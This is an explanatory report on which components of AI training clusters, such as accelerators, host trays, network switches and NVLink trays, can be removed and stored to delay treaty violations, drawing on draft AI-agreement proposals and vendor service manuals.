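# Which parts of an AI training cluster can be physically separated from its accelerators

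## Why take a training cluster apart, and what is in one?

An AI training cluster is a large collection of specialised processors, called accelerators, wired together so that thousands of them can work on one model at the same time. Nvidia designs most accelerators, which it calls graphics processing units (GPUs), and Google builds its own, called tensor processing units (TPUs). A cluster also includes the switches and cables that carry data between the accelerators, the equipment that supplies them with electricity, and the pipework that removes their heat. Several groups have proposed international agreements to halt or cap the training of the most capable AI systems, and any such agreement has to specify what happens to existing clusters.

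The parties could destroy the accelerators, which is expensive and slow to undo, or switch them off, which is cheap and quick to undo. An intermediate option is to remove a part the cluster cannot train without, store it elsewhere under guard, and leave the accelerators in place. This preserves the costly chips and prevents training until the part is returned. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty with commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), puts the price of 16 Nvidia H100 accelerators at about $500,000, or roughly $31,000 each. At that price, the accelerators in a cluster of 100,000 would cost about $3 billion.

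In nuclear arms control, this kind of measure is called de-alerting. It means keeping a weapon but making it slower to use, for instance by taking the warhead off a missile and storing it some distance away. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush ordered American strategic bombers to stand down from alert. Eight days later Mikhail Gorbachev announced that Soviet heavy bombers would do the same, with their nuclear weapons in storage at military depots. Both sides kept their bombers in service but would need longer to use them. The natural measure of a de-alerting step is therefore the time needed to reverse it. For the bombers, that is how long crews would take to fetch the weapons, load them and be ready to fly, during which the other side could notice and respond.

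For AI the corresponding measure is breakout time, the time between a party's decision to break an agreement and its reaching the prohibited capability. Scher and colleagues are chiefly worried about superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, and they count breakout time from when a group starts trying to build one until it succeeds. Training takes up part of that time, and it can be short on a big cluster. Their draft would ban any training run above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic arithmetic steps of a computation). Assuming H100s run at half their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, they calculate that a cluster of 1,000 would reach that limit in 11.7 days, a cluster of 10,000 in 1.2 days, and a cluster of 100,000 in about 2.8 hours.

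A cluster that stands idle but whole is therefore a restart and three hours away from a violation. With a part in storage the sum becomes, roughly:

breakout time ≈ reinstall time + training time

Reinstall time here runs from the decision to refit the stored part until the cluster can train again. (A third term comes in if the party still has research to do before it knows what to train.)

The first term matters less as the second grows. Scher and colleagues deliberately set the 10^24 limit slightly below the scale of models near the state of the art in August 2025. A run a hundred times larger would take the same 100,000 H100s about 12 days, and a run a thousand times larger would take nearly four months. If refitting the part takes a month, that is far longer than the three-hour run itself. It would more than triple the time to finish the 12-day run, but add only about a quarter to the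 four-month one.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, an earlier MIRI report, Scher and Thiergart (2024) write that verification and enforcement against a well-funded state should make a violation multiple orders of magnitude harder, for example by making a prohibited run take more than 100 times as long. Twelve days of refitting would lengthen the three-hour run by that much, but the 12-day run would need more than three years of refitting, which is not plausible for any part of a computer. Scher and Thiergart add that weaker measures can still be useful, especially in combination, and storing parts separately seems to be one of these weaker measures.

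### What the published proposals ask for

Scher and Thiergart catalogue dozens of ways to check that a state is keeping its commitments on AI. One group, on emergency chip shutdown, is closely related to this report's subject. One method in that group is to disconnect a whole data centre from both its main and backup power. They rate this as highly feasible within a year, because outsiders could confirm it from the site's power draw, what they know of its on-site generators and possibly thermal images. But it also shuts down any ordinary computing in the same building. A narrower method is to unplug particular chips or servers, with cameras or visiting inspectors to confirm it. Accelerators need racks, cooling and networking to run, so an operator has many ways to show that they are idle. The catalogue's example is to stack the chips on a table instead of leaving them in their racks.

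That table of chips is nearly a de-alerting measure, but Scher and Thiergart offer it as evidence that the chips are not running today. They do not ask how long reinstalling the chips would take. They also treat shutdown in general as a measure for emergencies and transitions, since idle accelerators earn nothing and may have been running services that people depend on.

The later draft treaty is more specific. Its Article V would give each country 120 days to move every cluster above the capacity of 16 H100s into facilities declared to an international technical body. MIRI calls this step chip consolidation. Large data centres could stay where they are, in private hands, if inspectors had access, but owners of small clusters might have to move them to bigger sites. Each country would file a register of its chips, their serial numbers where available, and their associated interconnects, and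 update it at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval. A broken chip would count as a working one until its destruction was certified.

Article VII covers how the chips are used once they are inside. If the technical body judges that it cannot verify their use well enough, the hardware must be powered off, and inspectors or another approved mechanism must keep confirming that it stays off. This could be common at first, because Scher and colleagues expect that verification would likely require either permanent on-site inspectors or powered-off chips until better monitoring technology matures.

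Scher and colleagues also consider destroying the chips. If the world decommissioned its existing chips and the factories that make them, they write, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others far more time to step in. But the world would lose the value of running today's AI services, and countries would lose the incentive to join that continued use of chips would give them. Scher and colleagues believe that inspectors can track chips and verify what they are doing, so they doubt that the longer breakout time is worth the loss. This is a judgement about how well monitoring works, and a reader with less faith in monitoring will want more delay. Separation would provide some of that delay while sacrificing less than destruction, though much of the same benefit is lost for as long as the part is missing, since an accelerator without power or cooling cannot run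 AI services.

The newest survey of the field is *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), from the Existential Risk Observatory. It sorts the policies in eight published proposals, including both MIRI documents, by the problem each policy addresses: making sure monitored facilities follow the rules, keeping track of new chips, or finding hidden ones. For the first problem, its fallback when monitoring leaves doubt is to power down the hardware and verify continuously that it is off. If doubt remains even then, the fallback is to shut down the entire facility. Koopmanschap and Barten consider complete shutdown reliable because consolidation puts every chip in a controlled building, where the operator can cut the power from a single point.

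Power that is cut at a single point can be restored at the same point. The argument therefore holds only as long as the inspectors are there and the host government lets them stay. If the government expels them, a shut facility has all its parts in place and needs only electricity to restart. Delay would be valuable in this case, but the survey's categories include little that would cause it. Four of the eight proposals include kill-switches, and three of those four also limit the bandwidth between chips, but no category covers removing parts and storing them elsewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten excluded proposals that introduce only a single policy, so their survey could have left out a paper devoted to this idea. Even so, no published proposal for an AI agreement appears to call for storing a cluster's parts away from its accelerators.

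A few provisions in the draft treaty come close to this. A country that withdraws would have to send its clusters abroad, into custody that the treaty's Executive Council approves, or make them permanently inoperable. Scher and colleagues also mention an alternative that they left out of the draft, which is to place key AI infrastructure in third countries that could seize it if its owner left the agreement. Both ideas move whole clusters, including the accelerators. The draft's definitions would already allow for separating individual parts, because "AI hardware" covers networking equipment, power supplies and cooling equipment as well as chips. Scher and Thiergart describe joint monitoring of everything that passes through a data centre's gates, with the START nuclear treaty as precedent, and think it feasible within two years. They propose it to stop chips from leaving, but monitors at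 the same gates could also stop stored parts from coming back in.

### Data, power and heat

Nvidia's recent training systems come as complete racks, which are tall cabinets that hold trays of equipment like drawers. Nvidia's *Hardware* guide to the DGX GB200, a rack with 72 GPUs, names most of the parts relevant to this report. The easiest way to learn them is to follow what flows through the rack.

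Training data travels from storage servers over a dedicated network to a compute tray, the sliding unit that holds the accelerators. Each of the rack's 18 compute trays has four GPUs, two general-purpose host processors, network adapters and some solid-state drives that can hold data until it is needed. The host processors pass work to the GPUs. Each GPU keeps the numbers it is working on in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips mounted in the same package as the GPU's processor. Here, "accelerator" means the whole sealed package, including the memory.

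One GPU cannot train a large model, so many GPUs work on different portions of the data or the model. They have to keep exchanging results, especially gradients, the corrections that training makes to the model's internal numbers. These exchanges travel over two separate networks.

The scale-up network, which Nvidia calls NVLink, runs inside the rack. Connectors at the back of each compute tray plug into a cartridge of plain copper cables, which leads to nine NVLink switch trays. These pass traffic between any two GPUs in the rack. Each switch tray holds two switch chips, and each chip has 72 ports, enough for one link to every GPU in the rack. Nvidia gives each tray's capacity as 57.6 terabits per second, so the nine trays together provide 7.2 terabits per second for each of the 72 GPUs.

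The scale-out network connects racks to one another over ordinary data-centre technology (InfiniBand or Ethernet) and is much slower than NVLink. In the newer GB300 racks, each GPU has one adapter for this network, and the module that plugs into the adapter has two ports of 400 gigabits per second. This gives each GPU 0.8 terabits per second, about a ninth of the NVLink bandwidth listed for a GB200 GPU.

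Copper does not carry such signals far, so data leaving the rack travels as light. A signal going from a GPU to another rack passes through the adapter to an optical transceiver, a finger-sized plug-in module that converts electrical signals to light. A fibre carries the light to a second transceiver, which converts it back to an electrical signal at the port of a network switch. If the destination is not connected to the same switch, the signal is converted to light again and crosses to a second layer of switches, then comes back down through the same kind of steps to its destination. Each optical link needs a transceiver at both ends, so a cluster needs many of them.

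Heavy flexible cables, called power whips, carry alternating current from a panel elsewhere in the room to the rack's power shelves. Each shelf is a rack unit full of power supplies that convert this to direct current at about 50 volts. The shelves feed a busbar, a metal conductor that runs up the back of the rack, and every tray draws its power from the busbar. A GB200 rack uses about 120 kilowatts. Each shelf has six 5.5-kilowatt supplies and can deliver 33 kilowatts, so four shelves can deliver 132 kilowatts, which is enough for the rack. NVIDIA installs eight so that the rack can keep running if four fail.

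Nearly all of that electricity ends up as heat. Liquid flows through metal cold plates that sit directly on the GPUs and host processors. Manifolds, vertical pipes at the back of the rack with a quick connector for every tray, supply the liquid and carry it away. Outside the racks, a coolant distribution unit (CDU), a pump and heat exchanger in one cabinet, transfers the heat to the building's water. Fans still cool the rest of the tray, including its network adapters and drives.

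### The reference block

NVIDIA's *Appendix B* lists the parts for clusters of one to eight GB300 racks. Every worked count from here on uses the eight-rack version, which has 576 GPUs, as the reference block. The figures below for switches, transceivers and fibres cover only the compute network, the scale-out network that carries training traffic between GPUs. A "fibre" here is one optical cable with a plug at each end, however many glass strands are inside.

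| Part | Sum | In the block | Relative to GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 8 racks × 72 | 576 | – |
| Compute trays | 8 racks × 18 | 144 | 1 for every 4 |
| NVLink switch trays | 8 racks × 9 | 72 | 1 for every 8 |
| Compute-network switches | listed directly | 44 | 1 for every 13 |
| Optical transceivers | 576 in adapters + 576 in the switch ports facing them + 1,152 between switches | 2,304 | 4 for each |
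| Fibres | 1,152 from adapters to switches + 1,152 between switches | 2,304 | 4 for each |

NVIDIA does not list NVLink switch trays in these tables, so the figure of 72 trays is based on the GB200, which has nine in a rack with the same 18 compute trays and 72 GPUs. The optical counts are consistent with each other, because the 2,304 transceivers have two ports each, and the total of 4,608 ports matches the number of ends on the 2,304 fibres.

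The figure of four transceivers per GPU comes from the network layout. The link from an adapter to a switch takes two, and the link from there to the second layer of switches takes two more. In NVIDIA's tables, the ratio is exactly four for clusters of two, four, six and eight racks. It is higher for odd numbers of racks, where the design includes switch capacity that the racks do not yet fill, and a single rack has six per GPU. At four per GPU, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have 400,000 transceivers and as many fibres. The true number is probably larger, because clusters of that size generally need a third layer of switches, and a full third layer would add two more transceivers per GPU.

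The block also has other networks, which carry stored data, users' traffic and the signals that administrators use to manage the machines. These networks have 27 switches and, adding up NVIDIA's entries, 1,284 more transceivers of several types. The compute network accounts for a little under two-thirds of the block's transceivers. An inspector would need to know which of the total of about 3,600 had carried training traffic, and whether one from the data-storage network could replace a compute-network transceiver that had been removed and put away.

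A block of 576 GPUs is small for frontier training, but it is well within the scope of the draft treaty. Scher and colleagues give a single GB200 rack as an example of a cluster that a country would have to declare. On their assumptions, the block would reach the 10^24 limit in about 20 days even if its GPUs were only as fast as H100s, and they are considerably faster.

### Three tests for every part

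The first question about any part is whether it is separable, meaning that technicians can remove it, store it elsewhere and refit it without damaging the part or the accelerator. The best evidence is usually the manufacturer's service manual. If the manual gives instructions for swapping the part in the field, the part was designed to come out. Removing it would probably break something if the manual calls for replacing the whole assembly instead. The definition includes storage because connectors collect dust and wear a little each time someone unplugs them, and parts that hold liquid need draining.

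The next question is what stops working when a part is removed. A rack without electricity does nothing. A rack that has lost only its links to other racks still has 72 GPUs joined by NVLink, which is a useful machine by most standards and may be what an agreement is meant to leave running. The answer also depends on spares and redundancy. Removing four of the eight power shelves from a GB200 rack would look drastic, but on the figures above, the remaining four could still run it.

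The last test is how long refitting takes across tens of thousands of accelerators. This is the time from a party's decision to refit until the cluster can train again, so it includes hauling the parts back from storage, plugging them in, and finding and fixing whatever does not work afterwards. A part that takes a minute to refit can still cause a long delay if there are 400,000 of them, though extra technicians would shorten it. A party that can buy replacements, or has some hidden in another building, can begin refitting at once, however far away the guarded warehouse is.

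## What cannot be taken off an accelerator?

Models cannot train without memory, but an accelerator's HBM is sealed in with its processor, and there is no practical way to take it out and put it back, unlike the memory sticks in many computers, which a technician can pull out by hand. Technicians can only remove a larger unit that contains the whole accelerator. The server's design determines the size of that unit and whether the host processors come out with it.

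### How the memory is built in

An HBM stack is a pile of memory dies, which are bare pieces of silicon. Semiconductor Engineering's *HBM4 Sticks With Microbumps, Postponing Hybrid Bonding* reports that each die is 30 to 50 micrometres thick, thinner than a sheet of paper, and describes stacks of 12 dies, with stacks of 16 coming. Vertical wires run through the silicon, and beads of solder called micro-bumps join each die to the one below. The manufacturer fills the gaps with resin or film, and the finished stack is less than a millimetre tall.

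The stack then goes to a packaging plant. *CoWoS Architecture Evolution for Next Generation HPC on 2.5D System in Package* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2023) describes the process at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes NVIDIA's GPUs. The plant sets the processor and the HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin base of silicon with dense copper wiring, and bonds them to it with micro-bumps spaced 30 to 60 micrometres apart. It surrounds the bumps with a resin called underfill, which sets, and then encases the dies in moulding compound. The plant solders this assembly to a substrate, which is in effect a small circuit board, and adds either a ring or a full lid. A film under the lid carries heat out of the chips.

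The paper mainly describes a newer interposer that replaces one large slab of silicon with several small pieces set in moulding compound, since large slabs are hard to make without defects. Removing the memory is just as hard with this design, because the micro-bumps, underfill and moulding compound are all still there.

Each Blackwell GPU joins two processor dies to eight HBM stacks, according to Epoch AI, a research institute. With 12 memory dies per stack, one package contains 96.

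### What removal would do

Removing one stack would require opening the package, cutting through the moulding compound, breaking the underfill's bond and melting the micro-bumps. Enough heat to melt the stack's solder would probably also soften the joints of its close neighbours. The underfill would not melt with the solder, so the stack would still have to be forced off, putting stress on dies thinner than paper.

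These joints can fail from temperature changes alone. *Module Stress Reduction for 2.5D TSV Based Heterogeneous Package* reports that temperature cycling between −65 and 125 °C cracked the underfill between a die and the interposer in test packages built with dummy chips.

How manufacturers deal with faulty memory is better evidence than reasoning about solder that HBM stacks can't be replaced once they are packaged. TrendForce (2025), a market-research firm, relayed a report in the South Korean outlet TheElec that NVIDIA now requires memory makers to test HBM stacks fully before shipping them for packaging. Before that, one faulty stack could ruin the whole package. If packaging plants could replace a faulty stack, they would have lost only the stack and some labour.

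Repairs in the field also leave the HBM stack in place. Under NVIDIA's *RMA Policy*, which sets out when a customer may return a GPU, the hardware first redirects data from a failing row of memory to a spare row. On Blackwell GPUs, a third such attempt in the same bank of memory brings in a spare channel, if one is left. When these options run out, the customer returns the GPU. On some Hopper GPUs, the generation before Blackwell, NVIDIA repairs memory by blowing fuses that permanently switch off the faulty channels. According to a Semiconductor Engineering article on chip-to-chip links, HBM connections also have spare lanes that can replace broken ones.

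Factories sometimes remove parts that underfill holds in place. SMT007 Magazine (2026) lists hot air, infrared heaters, softening chemicals and lasers among the methods, but these are for components on ordinary circuit boards, where the joints are much coarser. *Occamy* (2025) describes a research processor with HBM in which the pads facing the circuit board are 650 micrometres apart, while the openings for the memory's micro-bumps are only 45 micrometres wide.

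Later generations of HBM will probably be even harder to take apart. Memory makers expect to move eventually to hybrid bonding, which joins the dies directly, without bumps. Adeia's *Reworkable Die to Wafer Hybrid Bonding Processes* describes a way to remove a defective die, but only in a short window right after bonding, before the joint reaches full strength. Adeia promotes this technology and so has reason to present it favourably, yet it describes no way to remove a die from a finished package.

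There is one reported exception. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, claim that Chinese companies obtained HBM by importing it in packages with a cheap logic chip, which export rules allowed, and then desoldering the memory. They think the packages used weak, low-temperature solder to make the memory easy to remove. The memory was HBM2E, an older type, and the logic chip was not needed afterwards. If they are right, a manufacturer can design a package so that its memory can be salvaged. But this doesn't show that HBM would survive removal from an ordinary training accelerator, or that someone could put it back. TechInsights' *High Bandwidth Memory in NVIDIA HGX B300* reports on a 12-die stack extracted from a current NVIDIA accelerator, but the firm wanted it for cross-sections and layer-by-layer stripping, so the stack did not have to work again.

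### Why plug-in memory cannot replace it

A party that somehow lost its HBM could not make do with memory sticks. A GPU in a GB300 rack has 288 gigabytes of HBM and can move about 8 terabytes per second to and from it. Most of that speed comes from the number of wires. SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall* counts more than a thousand for a single stack of HBM3E, the type in these GPUs. Of these, 1,024 carry data, at roughly 8 gigabits per second each:

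8 stacks × 1,024 wires × 8 gigabits per second ≈ 65,500 gigabits, or 8.2 terabytes, per second

A stick of DDR5, the standard memory for servers, has 64 data wires. At 6.4 gigabits per second each, they together carry about 51 gigabytes per second. Matching the bandwidth of one GPU's HBM would take nearly 160 sticks, each with its own channel to the processor, and a typical server processor has eight to twelve channels.

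The wires also have to be short and very fine. In the Occamy chip, the wires between processor and memory are 2.5 micrometres wide and less than 4.9 millimetres long, and they almost completely fill the area of interposer they cross. No plug or socket has contacts that fine. The GPU's package also has no connections for memory sticks. A GPU can use its host processor's memory, but the link is much slower than HBM, and a GPU that fetched all its data that way would be idle most of the time.

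### The smallest unit that comes off

Accelerators on PCIe cards are the easiest to remove, because the cards plug into a standard slot like a desktop computer's graphics card. A technician shuts down the server, undoes a bracket and a power cable, and pulls out one accelerator. Large training clusters rarely use these cards, because the cards lack the fast links that join accelerators in bigger systems.

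In an eight-GPU server such as NVIDIA's DGX B300, each GPU package sits on its own module, and the eight modules attach to one large baseboard. The modules come off the baseboard in principle, but NVIDIA does not treat this as a job for the customer. The *DGX B300 Service Manual* (NVIDIA, 2025) lists the parts that customers can replace, including power supplies, fans, memory sticks and drives, but not the GPUs or the tray that holds them. For parts the manual leaves out, NVIDIA tells customers to ask its support staff. The *DGX H100/H200 Service Manual*, for the previous generations, has no chapter on GPUs either. The B300's GPU tray is plainly a separate unit, since it is accessible from the back of the machine. An operator with thousands of these servers presumably has staff who can remove the tray, but the published instructions do not show how.

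The GB200 and GB300 racks combine more parts on one board. In a GB200 compute tray, the GPUs share one or two compute boards with the host processors, a model called Grace, according to NVIDIA's guide to the system. Taking out such a board is possible but slow, as Lenovo's *Remove the GB200-NVL4 board* shows for a related design. The technician has to:

1. shut down the tray, take it out of its enclosure and open it;
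2. remove the NVLink bridge, the network adapters and all the internal cables;
3. unscrew the metal bars that carry power to the board;
4. attach a special handle to the GPUs' cold plate and loosen its 15 or 21 screws in a set order;
5. turn the cold plate over and fix it to a crossbar, without damaging the water loop;
6. clean off the old heat-conducting pads with alcohol;
7. undo five more screws, fit two lifting handles and raise the board out.

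The tool list includes two fixtures for the NVLink part, a torque wrench and a jig that is presumably for applying new thermal material when the board is reinstalled. Lenovo's *Replace components in the tray (Trained technician only)* restricts the job to trained staff. But the first step already removes the GPUs from the rack. The tray's power, coolant and NVLink connections are all at the back, and its network cables plug in at the front, so nobody storing accelerators would have a reason to take the tray apart.

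Google's recent TPUs come four to a tray, and cables connect the trays to host processors in separate servers. There appears to be no public service manual for these trays, so it is hard to say more about how they are removed.

| Design | Smallest practical unit | Accelerators in it | Host processors | Units for 100,000 accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCIe card | Card | 1 | Stay behind | 100,000 |
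| Eight-GPU server | GPU tray | 8 | Stay behind | 12,500 |
| GB200 or GB300 rack | Compute tray | 4 | Leave with the GPUs | 25,000 |
| Google TPU | TPU tray | 4 | Stay behind | 25,000 |

### Removing the host instead

Where the host processors can be separated from the accelerators, an agreement could remove the processors and leave the accelerators in place. This is easy in the DGX B300. The technician shuts down the server, labels and unplugs the cables, presses two buttons, and pulls a pair of levers to separate the motherboard tray from the connectors in the middle of the chassis. The tray then slides out. In its manual, NVIDIA warns against carrying the tray by the levers, which can bend or break, and against knocking the connectors at the back. It recommends a stress test of about 20 minutes after refitting the tray.

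The GPUs are useless without the motherboard tray. A GPU does not run an operating system, so it depends on software on the host to load the model and data and to send it instructions throughout training. Removing 12,500 motherboard trays would therefore disable 100,000 GPUs as completely as removing the GPUs themselves.

The weakness is that hosts are much easier to replace than accelerators. The tray is made for the DGX, but its processors and memory are standard server parts. NVIDIA also sells its eight-GPU baseboards to other server makers, which design their own host boards. A determined government could probably have new host boards built, or move the GPUs into other makers' servers. That would take engineering work and perhaps some months, but would not require an advanced chip factory.

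Removing smaller pieces of the host gives less protection. The memory sticks come out of their sockets by hand, but the technician has to remove the whole motherboard tray to reach them. A B300 has two host processors, each with eight memory channels and two sticks per channel, for a total of 32 sticks. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have 400,000, all of a type that is generally available to buy. Storing the trays with the sticks still in them would be simpler and more secure.

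Removing the internal drives is even less useful, because they mostly hold copies of data kept on shared storage, and servers can generally boot over a network without a boot drive.

NVIDIA's list for the B300 and Lenovo's list for its GB200 tray both include a replaceable control module called a DC-SCM. It typically contains the management controller, a small computer that switches the server on and monitors it. The server would probably not start normally without the module. A cluster's worth of these modules would take up little room, but they follow an open industry standard and contain no scarce chips, so a party could buy or build more.

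In the Grace-based trays, none of the main host parts can be removed separately. The memory is soldered down, and Lenovo's list of replaceable parts includes the complete board but no memory module or host processor. Storing the reference block's 288 host processors therefore requires storing its 576 GPUs as well.

### Carrying the accelerators away

The accelerators themselves could go into storage while the racks, switches, cables, power equipment and cooling stay in place. The draft treaty's rules on registering and moving chips would already cover their transfer to a warehouse.

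The bulk of the compute trays is manageable. Each is one rack unit high, about 4.4 centimetres, so the 18 trays in a rack make a stack 80 centimetres tall. If a tray takes up about 0.02 cubic metres and packing triples that, the reference block's 144 trays would need less than 9 cubic metres, which fits in one lorry. The trays from a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would fill about 22 forty-foot shipping containers. Most of what stays behind is bulkier. The racks alone would take up many times the space, and the pumps and electrical equipment are heavier and harder to move. Optical transceivers are the exception, since 400,000 of them at about 30 cubic centimetres each come to 12 cubic metres before packing, compared with 500 for the trays.

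Nothing in these experiments suggests that a packaged GPU would decay on a shelf. Hu and colleagues put their test packages through 1,500 cycles between −40 and 125 °C, 1,500 hours at 150 °C and 264 hours of hot, humid air, and found no significant change in electrical resistance. These were test structures, not finished accelerators, and the cracked underfill in the other experiment shows that harsher cycling can do damage, but a dry warehouse is far gentler than these tests. Handling is the greater danger. A careless push can bend the dense connectors at the back of a compute tray, static can damage its electronics, and its cooling loop needs draining before storage. A power shelf or a copper cable would survive rougher treatment.

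An accident would also cost more. At the H100 price of about $31,000, a tray's four GPUs are worth about $125,000, so if handling ruined one tray in a hundred, a 100,000-GPU cluster would lose about $31 million of accelerators. That is 1 per cent of their value, which a government might accept. Verification is a bigger worry, because inspectors could not take the operator's word that 250 trays had broken on the way. Those trays would hold 1,000 accelerators, enough to reach the draft treaty's training limit in under 12 days if they were working H100s.

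In return, an agreement would remove the accelerator, which is the hardest part to replace. Many companies make transceivers, memory sticks and power supplies, and a country could stockpile them without attracting much notice. Very few companies can make frontier accelerators, and every one would already be tracked under the agreements being discussed. A country that expelled the inspectors would have working racks but no accelerators to put in them, unless it had hidden some elsewhere or could retrieve the stored ones.

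The main objection is about who stores the removed parts. Switches are of little use without accelerators, but compute trays with their host processors and memory are most of a cluster, and a custodian with its own empty racks could use them. A government might reasonably agree to let a rival guard its cables but not its GPUs. If the trays stay on the government's own territory instead, it could seize them on the day it leaves the agreement, and the delay would shrink to the time needed to drive them to the data centre and slide them in.

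## Can the network switches be removed?

Technicians can remove most network switches intact. The main exception is the NVLink switch chips in eight-GPU servers, which sit on the same board as the GPUs. A government might give up its switches even if it refused to let a rival guard its GPUs.

An agreement that removed a cluster's scale-out switches would disconnect its racks from one another, but more than one company sells switches that could replace them. The scale-up switches, NVLink switches, would be much harder to replace because they come only from NVIDIA. But with those removed, every GPU could still reach the others over the scale-out network, at about a ninth of the speed.

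### Leaf, spine and core

No single switch has enough ports for a large cluster, so engineers arrange switches in tiers. Leaf switches connect directly to the adapters in the compute trays, and spine switches connect the leaves to one another. In the largest clusters, a third tier of core switches connects groups of spines.

NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics* guide for GB200 clusters gives switch counts for up to 9,216 GPUs, or 128 racks. Each rack has four leaf switches, and each leaf serves 18 GPUs, one from every compute tray. Eight racks make up a unit of 576 GPUs with 32 leaf and 24 spine switches. Connecting 16 of these units takes another 144 core switches, for a total of 1,040, or about one switch for every nine GPUs. At that ratio, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have about 11,000 switches.

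An agreement could remove one tier or all of them:

| Tiers removed | Switches to store | GPUs that can still communicate |
|---|---|---|
| Core | 144 | 16 groups of 576 |
| Spine | 384 | 128 racks of 72 |
| Spine and core | 528 | 128 racks of 72 |
| All | 1,040 | 128 racks of 72 |

Removing only the core tier does little, because each group left behind is as big as the reference block. Under the H100 assumptions used earlier, a group that size would reach the draft treaty's training limit in about 20 days.

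Removing the spines is much more effective. Each leaf in this design connects only GPUs in its own rack, which NVLink already joins. Without the spines, no training traffic can leave the rack over this network, and the core switches have nothing to connect. Removing the 512 leaves as well would more than double the number of switches to store without separating any more GPUs.

The reason to take the leaves anyway is that an operator could turn some of them into spines. All 44 compute-network switches in the reference block are the same model, an Ethernet switch called the SN5600. NVIDIA lists only the total, but the likeliest split is 32 leaves and 12 spines. (A compute tray has eight network ports, and one leaf for each port position in every pair of racks makes 32.) Suppose inspectors removed the 12 spines. The block's GPUs have 1,152 network ports at 400 gigabits per second. For a two-tier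 network to run at full speed, each of these needs three switch ports, one facing the GPU and one at each end of the link between leaf and spine:

1,152 × 3 = 3,456 switch ports needed

32 leaves × 128 ports = 4,096 switch ports available

The leaf switches left behind would therefore have enough ports to rebuild the whole network without losing bandwidth. Twenty-eight of the 32 would be enough, even though the layout would leave some ports unused. Rebuilding would mean moving thousands of fibres and reconfiguring the switches, but the operator would not need to buy or retrieve any switches.

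Removing all 44 switches would still leave a way to connect the GPUs, because the block has another 11 SN5600s in the network that carries stored data and users' traffic. Six of these could act as leaves, with 96 GPUs on each, and two as spines. That would connect every GPU in the block at about a sixth of the original bandwidth between leaves, with three switches left over for storage traffic. An agreement would have to require removing these 11 switches too, or replacing them with models too slow to be useful for training. Replacing them may be better if the racks are to keep running AI services, since the racks need some way to receive data.

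Many large networks also have built-in redundancy. In a published Cisco design for GB300 racks, the two ports on each adapter can connect to two separate networks, called planes. NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics* guide for a 512-server cluster says that if a switch fails in this arrangement, the job continues at half its original bandwidth. Removing every switch in one plane would look like a large concession because half the switches would be gone, but every GPU would still be connected to every other. Inspectors would have to remove at least the spines from both planes.

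Cisco's design also illustrates how easily a party could replace scale-out switches. Cisco competes with NVIDIA in networking, yet it offers a network for NVIDIA's racks, whereas NVLink is proprietary to NVIDIA. Ethernet switches are also common in data centres that do no AI training. A country might struggle to find 11,000 of the fastest models at short notice, but it could start with slower ones from those data centres.

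### Taking out a scale-out switch

A scale-out switch is a flat metal box that slides into a rack on rails. NVIDIA ships an older Ethernet model, the SN2410, with a rail kit. A standalone NVLink switch mounts in much the same way. To remove one under NVIDIA's instructions, a technician unplugs the data connectors, then the power cords, removes the ground wire, and undoes the side bolts while someone supports the weight. The box then slides out. NVIDIA's *Installation and Configuration* page for such switches calls for at least two people to mount one safely.

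Unplugging the fibres takes more care than undoing the bolts. In the reference block, 3,456 fibre ends plug into the 44 switches, or about 79 per switch. The transceivers can stay in the switch ports or come out separately.

Each of those fibres should go back into the port it came from. The network's layout depends on GPUs in the same position in different trays sharing a leaf switch, and a fibre in the wrong port can slow traffic or leave a link dead. The operator therefore needs a port map, which records the two ports each fibre connects. Labels on the cables can carry the same information. NVIDIA's *I/O Tray Removal and Installation* procedure, for the older DGX-2 server, has the technician label every cable before unplugging it and follow the labels when reconnecting it.

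The software should be easier to restore. An Ethernet switch normally stores its own settings, so it can start up with its old configuration when it returns to the same position. An operator can load a backup onto a replacement switch or one that was wiped before storage. InfiniBand networks need less of this work because a program called the subnet manager discovers which switches are present and works out the routes. If the operator updated the rest of the cluster while the switches were away, they may also need new firmware, the low-level software built into the hardware. Large operators automate most of this work, so lost settings would not delay a determined one for long, though lost labels on tens of thousands of fibres might.

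### Taking out an NVLink switch tray

The NVLink switches in a GB300 rack are easier to disconnect. Each sits in a tray one rack unit high, and the tray's important connectors are all at the back. Lenovo's *NVLink switch tray rear view* shows connectors for the copper cable cartridges, a busbar connector, and a coolant inlet and outlet. Sliding the tray forward separates it from all of these. There is no port map to restore because the cartridges stay in the rack and their wiring is fixed.

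A rack has nine of these trays. Lenovo lists each at 17 kilograms, compared with 29 for a compute tray, so the nine weigh 153 kilograms. The reference block's 72 trays weigh about 1.2 tonnes, and the 12,500 trays in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would weigh a little over 210 tonnes.

In Lenovo's *Remove an NVLink switch tray* instructions, the technician powers off the tray using the rack shutdown procedure, disconnects the external cables, opens the handles on both sides, and slides the tray out until it stops. The equipment list includes a wheeled lift to support the tray, covers for the NVLink connectors, and caps for the coolant connectors. Lenovo's *Remove a compute tray* describes the next steps for a compute tray, which has the same kinds of connectors. The technician presses a latch on each rail to free the tray, moves it onto the lift, and immediately fits the covers and caps. The technician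 then removes the tray's inner rails and drains its coolant.

The covers matter because a bent contact could disable a link between a GPU and a switch chip. If the damage is on the cartridge side, the fault stays in the rack after workers remove the tray. Lenovo also warns against having several trays open at once, because the rack could tip over. A crew would therefore empty each rack one tray at a time, though many crews could work on different racks at the same time.

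Lenovo's *NVLink switch tray replacement (trained technician only)* restricts the work to technicians whom Lenovo's service arm has certified. NVIDIA lists only three parts that GB200 customers can replace themselves: the power supply modules, the module that manages them, and the cache drives. These restrictions have more to do with warranties and the risk of spills than with whether the tray comes out intact. A company with thousands of racks will have qualified people on site, and a government could train more. An inspectorate would probably have its own people watch while the operator's staff did the work.

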